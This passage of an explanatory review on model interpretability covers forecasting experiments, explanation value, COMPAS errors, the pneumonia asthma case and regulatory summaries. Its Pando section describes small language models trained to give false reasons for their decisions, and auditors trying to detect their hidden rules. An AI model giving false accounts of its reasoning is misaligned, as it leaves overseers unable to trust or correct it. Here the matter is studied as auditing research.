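A larger sample could show whether the improvement is real, but not whether it came from understanding the model. The plots also show how rentals depend on the weather and the time of day, so people who declined the model could use them to improve their own forecasts. The effect may also be weak because participants saw the plots only once and perhaps didn't study them.

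### Sales forecasts with visible components

In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) kept the explanation on the screen while participants worked. Participants reviewed forecasts of daily food sales at Walmart, covering 14 days for each of three products, and could change them before approving them. A statistical program made each forecast by starting with a general level of sales and adding the effects of the season, the weekday and special events.

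One version of the software showed only the forecast. A second version also showed the forecast's components. For Memorial Day in 2016, for example, it showed a level of 72 units, minus 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for a Monday, plus 43.1 for the holiday, for a forecast of about 70. In a third version, users could change the components, for instance by redrawing the yearly pattern. After exclusions, each version had 75 to 78 participants.

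| Version of the software | Share of forecasts changed | Size of changes | Error relative to the unchanged forecast | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Components visible | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Components visible and adjustable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

The size of changes is the total amount people changed the forecasts, divided by the total change needed to make them perfect. An error above 1 means the changes made the forecasts worse overall.

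People who saw the components made significantly smaller changes overall, but their final forecasts were not significantly more accurate. Those who could adjust the components changed fewer forecasts, but their changes were often extreme. They were also significantly less satisfied than people who saw only the forecast, and said they understood the model least. People who saw only the forecast said they understood the model best, although they had received no explanation of it, so such ratings are poor evidence of transparency.

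Two features of the experiment make the results hard to interpret. First, Feddersen offered the three versions as separate online jobs at the same time, and the one without explanations paid the most per hour because it took less time. Experienced workers may have picked that version and made more changes to earn a bonus. Second, the bonus rewarded improvements without penalizing mistakes, and participants had no special knowledge of the products. Leaving a forecast alone was usually wise, but participants could have done so because they trusted the model or because they made no effort.

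### One model as rules or as points

How researchers display a model also matters when everyone can see all of it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model in two forms, a set of logical rules and a score that adds up points. The two forms were logically equivalent, so they gave the same answer in every case.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a missed payment, high debts and a new job. The lender can write this policy as a score, with one point for each condition and refusal at two or more points, or as rules that list the three possible pairs of conditions.

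Participants relied more on the score than on the rules, but they made more costly errors with it. When the score's coefficients were not whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rules. In the example, the conditions could earn 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 points, with refusal at 2.3 or more. Every decision would be the same, but the sum would look more complicated.

The rules and the score had the same predictions, number of outputs and visibility, so none of these can explain the difference in reliance. This is a problem for using reliance to measure transparency, because the same visible model would be rated differently depending on its notation. The result also counts against the assumption that a more compact form is always better. The score in the example is shorter than the rules, but the score format led to more serious errors in the experiment.

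### Studies that change the model too

Field studies often compare two models that companies could use in practice, but the models' predictions usually differ too. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment at a large multinational fashion company whose employees decided how many products to send to each store. Some recommendations came from an interpretable model and others from an uninterpretable one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and made better decisions with it.

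The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, including ten who made the decisions. They propose that employees engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting advice because they overestimated their understanding of how a complex process worked. MIT Sloan's summary of the research for managers describes the uninterpretable model as harder to question. Respected colleagues had also helped develop and test that model, and the interviews suggested that this may have reassured employees who could not inspect it.

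Two models with similar performance can make different recommendations. Suppose a store needs 10 shirts and an employee plans to send 9. One model recommends 8 and the other 12. Both are wrong by two, but the employee will probably accept 8 more readily because it is closer to 9. If the model that recommends 8 is the uninterpretable one, it will have higher acceptance even if seeing inside a model has no effect. Two models can also differ in how finely they report their advice.

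The field experiment is useful evidence about which system worked better for that company, under real conditions and with experienced staff. It cannot show what would have happened if the company had hidden the interpretable model's workings or revealed the other system's. Bell and colleagues' comparison of trees and regressions with a random forest has the same limitation.

### Effects on simulation, reliance and error detection

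The evidence is strongest for simulation, which means predicting a model's output. In two experiments, nearly 1,600 people tried to simulate a model. Seeing its formula helped them when it had two features but not when it had eight. Both experiments used linear formulas and laypeople, so the point at which a model becomes too long to simulate may be different for experts or for decision lists.

Studies have not found a general effect of seeing inside a model on how much people rely on it. Reliance did not change significantly in the price and bicycle experiments, but people who saw the components of a sales forecast altered it less. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared a black box with interpretable models, taking account of what people already believed and how much reliance the information justified. They found that interpretable models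 can cause people to rely on them too much, and that how much they do so varies between models that seem equally interpretable.

What people see inside a model can also make them rely on it less. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied lending decisions based on an AI's predictions of who would default. Participants overrode the AI's profit-maximising recommendations more often when explanations showed that it penalised women or people who were not white. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. An average effect of transparency on reliance may therefore combine increased trust among some people with reduced trust among others.

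In the price experiments, seeing a model's internals made people worse at detecting its errors, but only when they saw the model before forming their own estimate and received no warning. All of this evidence comes from one research team and concerns one kind of mistake, an excessive price for extra bathrooms. Participants could notice the odd layout without seeing the formula, so the experiments provide little evidence about mistakes that people can find only by looking inside a model.

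*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* shows that explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice in some situations, and argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. The contrast with the price experiments suggests that the effect depends on whether people think using an explanation is worth the effort.

### The missing comparison with coarse outputs

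None of these experiments with fixed predictions varied the number of output levels. In the price experiments, every group saw prices rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the results show the effect of a visible formula only at that level of detail. The formula did let people recover the unrounded price, such as $1,015,000 instead of $1.0 million, but rounding changes a price by at most $50,000. The experiments on calibrated coarsening varied the output levels but hid the model's internals from everyone.

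A combined experiment would need four groups. Two would see exact prices, and two would see only "below $1 million" or "$1 million and above". One group in each pair would also see the formula. This would show whether seeing the formula affects people's decisions equally at both levels of detail. Because people could use the formula to work out the exact price, the researchers could add a comparison that uses a decision list whose only outputs are the two price ranges.

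## What does seeing inside a model add once its outputs are known?

Besides running experiments with fixed predictions, researchers can calculate how much an explanation would improve the best possible decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the improvement is zero for an ideal reasoner. An explanation method calculates its result from the features of a case and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both could do the same calculation, so the explanation adds no information, just as cutting a score into bands adds none to the score.

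Any benefit must therefore come from people not using all the information they already have. Guo and colleagues measure how large that benefit could be and how much of it people achieve.

### Potential and actual gains

Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees information V about each case and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Without any information about individual cases, that reasoner takes the same action every time and earns R(∅).

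In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if it doesn't, and skipping it scores 0.5. Suppose half of all patients have a shadow on their X-ray and, independently, half have a fever. The risk of disease is 10 percent with neither sign, 30 percent with a fever alone, 70 percent with a shadow alone and 90 percent with both. The overall risk is 50 percent, so treating everyone alike averages 0.5. The best policy is to order a biopsy for patients with a shadow and skip it for the rest, which averages 0.65. Suppose the doctor instead orders biopsies for patients with a fever, averaging 0.55, and then averages 0.58 after seeing an explanation that points to the shadow.

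| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(features) − R(∅) | 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 |
| Human-complementary value | R(features) − R(the person's own decisions) | 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 |
| Behavioural value | Person's payoff with the explanation − payoff without it | 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03 |

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from the features, and it is the same for every explanation. The human-complementary value is the part that the doctor's own decisions miss. Here the explanation provides less than a third of it.

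Guo and colleagues also calculate what an explanation would be worth to an ideal reasoner who saw nothing else. This value can be higher for a coarse output than for a disclosure of how the model works. In the example, the label "risk above 50 percent" is worth 0.15 by itself because it identifies exactly the patients who need a biopsy, while a true statement of how much fever added to the score is worth only 0.05. The label also meets the paper's definition of an explanation, since a program can calculate it from the prediction.

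### Real and random highlights

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when they saw the words that most affected a model's predictions, and by 8 points when they saw similar reviews. But it also rose by 7 points (95 percent interval 3 to 10) when a program highlighted words at random. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so a behavioural value above zero doesn't show that anyone learned how the model works.

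*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted an image classifier's outputs less accurately with meaningless explanations than with none. A trial that compares an explanation with no explanation should therefore include a third group that sees a meaningless one.

In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of these explanations contained almost no information about the answer that people's own judgements didn't already contain, so a calculation beforehand would have predicted the poor result.

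A third application was an audit to decide whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments, using a list of the model's most important internal features. The potential gain levelled off after three features. Another language model, standing in for human auditors, was 2 points more accurate with three features and 4 points more accurate with five, well short of the potential gain.

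### Decision trees hidden in language models

An ideal reasoner knows how often every combination of features and outcomes occurs, but an auditor usually has only some of a model's outputs and perhaps its owner's description of it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured what seeing inside the model adds to that limited information.

The experiment used 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or violating a safety policy. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the ten fields describing each case. A third of the copies learned to give true reasons for their answers, a third to give false reasons that named irrelevant fields, and a third to give no reasons.

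The evaluator was a pair of larger language models. One read ten cases with the hidden model's answers and wrote a rule, and the other applied it to 90 new cases. Some evaluators also received the hidden model's own reasons, or the results of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

The paper proves a limit on what such a tool can add. Let D be the ten cases and answers, V the model's account of itself, W the tool's results, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Then

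0 ≤ best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term is conditional mutual information, the amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The formula measures it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A tool that supplies 0.02 nats can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and a tool that supplies no information can't raise it.

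The limit is useful mainly when the tool provides little information. If an auditor can only guess between two equally likely answers and the tool reveals the right one, the formula allows a gain of 59 points, but accuracy can rise by only 50, from 50 to 100 percent. Information can also leave accuracy unchanged, as when an auditor who was 90 percent sure of an answer becomes 95 percent sure and still gives it.

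| What the evaluator used | Copies without reasons | Copies with true reasons | Copies with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten answers and the model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten answers and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten answers and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
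| Ten answers and a search through decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the model's descriptions of itself were true, asking it worked best. Otherwise, gradients and relevance patching worked best, adding about 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each field, and relevance patching is a related method that traces the answer back to the fields. Circuit tracing and the other tools gave no reliable benefit.

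Relevance patching helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. For copies without reasons, it raised the score for naming fields, which penalizes both missed and wrongly named ones, from 62 to 78 out of 100. The evaluators often knew which fields mattered but not the exact cut-offs. With trees that used four fields, they predicted only 57 to 61 percent of answers correctly. Every tree had the same two outputs, so the decline in accuracy came from more complicated internals.

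The program in the last row of the table makes the gains harder to interpret. Without looking inside the model, it searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote. For copies with false reasons, it did almost as well as relevance patching. It had an advantage because it was designed to search for trees and the rule was a tree, but its success shows that the language-model evaluators didn't get everything they could from the ten answers. The proven limit applies to the best possible predictors, and the evaluators were imperfect, so a tool may have helped them partly by drawing attention to patterns already visible in the outputs.

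Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues made the conditions easy by using a small model, labelled fields and simple rules. They let an AI research agent try 78 variants over about 25 hours, and it improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points. They infer that auditing larger models would be at least as difficult, but their evaluators could not choose which cases to query, which a real auditor can often do.

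### Why a coarse score supplies no information of this kind

If an auditor already has the exact COMPAS scores of ten defendants, the published cut-offs determine their labels. The labels W are then a function of the scores D, so their conditional information given D is zero and they cannot improve the auditor's predictions.

The measure also stays at zero if the company withdraws the scores and gives everyone only labels, because the company still hasn't disclosed anything about its formula. Under the entropy measure, by contrast, a secret score counted as more explainable after the same kind of change.

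How much information a company adds by disclosing its formula depends on how coarse the outputs are. Disclosure can remove only the uncertainty that remains, and an output with fewer levels can leave less of it. But coarse outputs also reveal less to begin with, so disclosure can add more. Suppose a secret formula starts from an unknown value and adds an unknown weight for each yes to nine yes-or-no questions. If an auditor sees exact totals, ten queries are enough to learn the whole formula. Answering no to every question gives the starting value, and answering yes to one question at a time gives the weights. Publishing the formula then adds nothing. If the auditor sees only whether the total exceeds a cut-off, the same ten queries usually leave the weights uncertain, and publishing the formula adds a lot.

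A value of zero could therefore mean that the model is secret, or that the auditor had already worked out a published rule from its outputs.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn each explanation into a predictor and check how well it reproduces the model on new cases. One kind of explanation they use is the partial dependence curve, which shows the average prediction when everyone in the data receives the same value of one feature. To rebuild the model's prediction for a new case, they read each feature's curve at that case's value and add up the readings. They adjust only the overall level, so that a flexible fitting procedure can't make up for a poor explanation.

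The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect copy of the model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the model's average output. On 13 real data sets, SHAP scored 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, all the scores fell below zero, so the score depends on an explanation's content.

One of their controls used only the model's outputs, with no explanation method. They grouped cases by the value of each feature, averaged the model's predictions in each group, and used the averages as curves. With a fitted weight for each curve, this control scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP. The explanation methods added only 0.02 to 0.04 to this simple summary of the outputs. Like interaction strength, the partial dependence score is the same for a secret model and a published copy of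 it.

Coarse outputs score lower on this test when coarsening creates interactions. Selbæk and Hammer prove that with independent features, partial dependence curves give the best possible additive summary, so the score is 1 minus the interaction strength. For the nine-question form, with each answer equally likely to be yes or no, the score falls from 1 when the output is the number of yeses to 0.02 when the output is only whether all nine answers are yes.

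They also tested other measures by damaging explanations and checking whether each measure scored the intact or the damaged version higher. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few features scored the intact version higher only 32 and 35 percent of the time, worse than chance. Random noise often exaggerated one feature's effect, which made the damaged explanation look simpler. Their own test scored the intact version higher 97 percent of the time, but it can't show whether a person would understand the explanation, since one spread over forty features could score well and be useless to a reader.

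### One wrong answer in a parole file

The quantiser theory left out input errors and dataset shift, two problems for which transparency should matter. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, was refused parole in July 2016 partly because an input error made his COMPAS score wrong. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) traces the error to Question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator ticked yes, although Rodríguez had not had an infraction in ten years.

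Rodríguez could see the wrong answer but not the formula, so he had no direct way to tell whether the error affected his score. He compared his results with those of other prisoners and found one whose answers differed from his only on question 19. A reassessment changed another prisoner's answer to that question from yes to no, and that prisoner's final score dropped from 8 to 1. These comparisons in effect let Rodríguez query the model with one input changed.

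If the rule had been visible, he would not have needed the other prisoners. Had the published form given seven points for a yes to question 19, he could have subtracted them and shown the board his corrected score. The drop from 8 to 1 was in another man's score, so he never learned what his own corrected score would have been.

A partial disclosure might not have been enough. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* discusses a published formula for a different COMPAS scale, which predicts violent reoffending. The formula lists inputs such as age and history of noncompliance, but gives each weight only as the letter w. A prisoner could use it to tell whether a wrong answer raises or lowers the score, but not by how much.

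Coarse outputs make errors harder to find by comparing outputs. On the ten-point scale, someone comparing two files can always see a wrong answer that moves the score by one point. With three labels, they can see it only if the score moves between 4 and 5 or between 7 and 8, which are two of the nine possible steps. Someone who has the rule and the answers can find the error whether the output is a score or a label.

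However, the rule could not have shown whether the answer was wrong. Question 19 asks for an opinion, and Rodríguez needed his clean record to challenge the answer. Even after a prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, nobody produced a new assessment. Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the board released him.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

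Dataset shift can be harder to notice than an input error, because a model may fit all past records and fail only when someone uses it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the mid-1990s, when researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

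A hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would remove the treatment that had made their risk low. Suppose 5 percent of them die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it. A model that predicts a 5 percent risk of death looks accurate on all past records, including those held back for testing, but becomes wrong once the hospital acts on it.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in that project. On one data set, when a patient who died was paired with one who survived, they gave the patient who died the higher predicted risk in 86 percent of pairs, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression. The researchers still rejected them as too risky. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they couldn't tell what other such patterns the networks contained. They instead used logistic regression,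 whose weight for asthma they could correct by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model:

risk score = constant + one term for each feature + terms for some pairs of features.

Each term in the model is a graph or a heat map that a doctor can inspect, delete or redraw. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7 percent of the time, slightly better than a random forest (84.6 percent) or logistic regression (84.3 percent). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or a history of chest pain also received earlier or more aggressive care.

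In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned patterns for chest pain and heart disease similar to the asthma rule. Nobody noticed at the time, because the program that found the asthma rule had no rules about these conditions. Reading one transparent model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another model has learned from the same data.

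Outputs alone could have exposed the asthma problem if someone had thought to run the same patient through the network with and without asthma. With the additive model, a doctor can read all 56 terms and find a problem without suspecting it beforehand. Recognizing the problem still depends on what the doctor knows. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) proves that explanations can't improve people's understanding of a model's errors without assumptions about what people already know of the task.

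Whether the asthma pattern is an error also depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the same pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care patients usually receive.

### Do people find such problems when they can look?

The pneumonia case shows that experts can find a hidden problem in a model when they can see inside it, but it doesn't show how often they would. The closest experiments test whether people notice that a model relies on the wrong features, which is only part of recognising dataset shift.

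In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared explanations of a model with its outputs alone. They generated artificial images and controlled which attributes influenced the model, so they could check whether their 240 participants identified those attributes correctly. Participants who simply compared images with the model's predictions did better than those who saw explanations based on concepts, and about as well as those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change. However, the counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

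In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), some participants saw heat maps from a model that had learned misleading correlations. These maps should have warned them, but neither faulty nor accurate heat maps significantly changed participants' accuracy, trust in the predictions or understanding of the model.

Other information can also distract people from a problem. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, using explanations from a discriminatory model. Some explanations included extra material, such as accuracy statistics, that could make the model seem fair and useful. As the title indicates, this material led to unjustified support for the model.

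These studies used images or explanations of black boxes, so they don't directly test a visible rule list. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did show people a whole formula, and it made some of them worse at noticing an inflated apartment price.

### A regulator who sees part of a complex model

A regulator who cannot follow a complex model could ban it and require a simple one, or allow it and check a partial explanation of it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these policies mathematically.

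In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment, while the regulator wants somewhat different ones, which might, for example, differ less between racial groups. The regulator sees only a summary of the lender's model, a linear regression of its predictions on a few variables, and can dictate the regression's coefficients. The lender controls everything the summary leaves out. Under the alternative policy, the lender may use only a linear formula with a few variables, and the regulator controls all of it.

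If the two disagree about the right prediction for the same applicant, the complex model is better for the regulator when

unexplained part of the disagreement < unexplained part of the regulator's ideal model.

Both sides are average squared errors that remain after fitting the best linear formula with the allowed variables.

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from whether an applicant has a past default and whether they have a home-equity loan. The two facts are independent, and each is true of half of all applicants. A past default lowers the prediction by 8 points from the average, and its absence raises it by 8. The lender wants a home-equity loan to raise the prediction by 4 points and its absence to lower it by 4, but the regulator wants 3 points each way. Suppose also that the summary or the simple formula can use only past defaults. The complex model uses the lender's 4 points,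 so it is off by 1 point from what the regulator wants, for a squared error of 1. The simple formula ignores home-equity loans, so it is off by 3 points, for a squared error of 9. If the regulator wanted only 1 point each way, the complex model's squared error would be 9 and the simple formula's would be 1, so the simple formula would be better.

The regulator could reduce the error to zero by checking home-equity loans, the only point of disagreement. A general-purpose explanation would use past defaults instead, because they have more influence on the predictions. According to the theory, a regulator should therefore choose variables that predict the disagreement, even if they explain little of the model's average behaviour.

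Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on the credit records of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables, and the simple models and summaries used five. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent.

| Model and policy | Gap in approval rates between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.6 points | 0.093 |
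| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 0.114 |
| Complex, general-purpose summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 points | 0.103 |

Both kinds of summary led to more accurate predictions and a smaller gap in approvals than the simple models did. The targeted summary nearly eliminated that gap, but the average difference in scores was still larger than under the regulator's simple model.

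The regulator does this without looking inside the model, since anyone who can run cases through a model can fit a regression to its outputs. Coarsening a complex score into bands doesn't help a lender pass as transparent either, because the result is still not a linear formula with five variables.

The theory assumes that the regulator can verify the summary, knows the distribution of the data and knows what the ideal predictions would be. It also covers one kind of dataset shift, in which the mix of applicants changes but similar applicants still repay at the same rate. In that case, a flexible model needs no restriction if the lender has enough data on every kind of applicant the regulator cares about. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, a change in treatment would have changed the risk of otherwise identical patients. A regulator who knew about the asthma problem could have dictated the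 coefficient for asthma in the summary. But the theory gives no way to choose variables for a problem that nobody suspects, such as the effect of chest pain in the old neural network.
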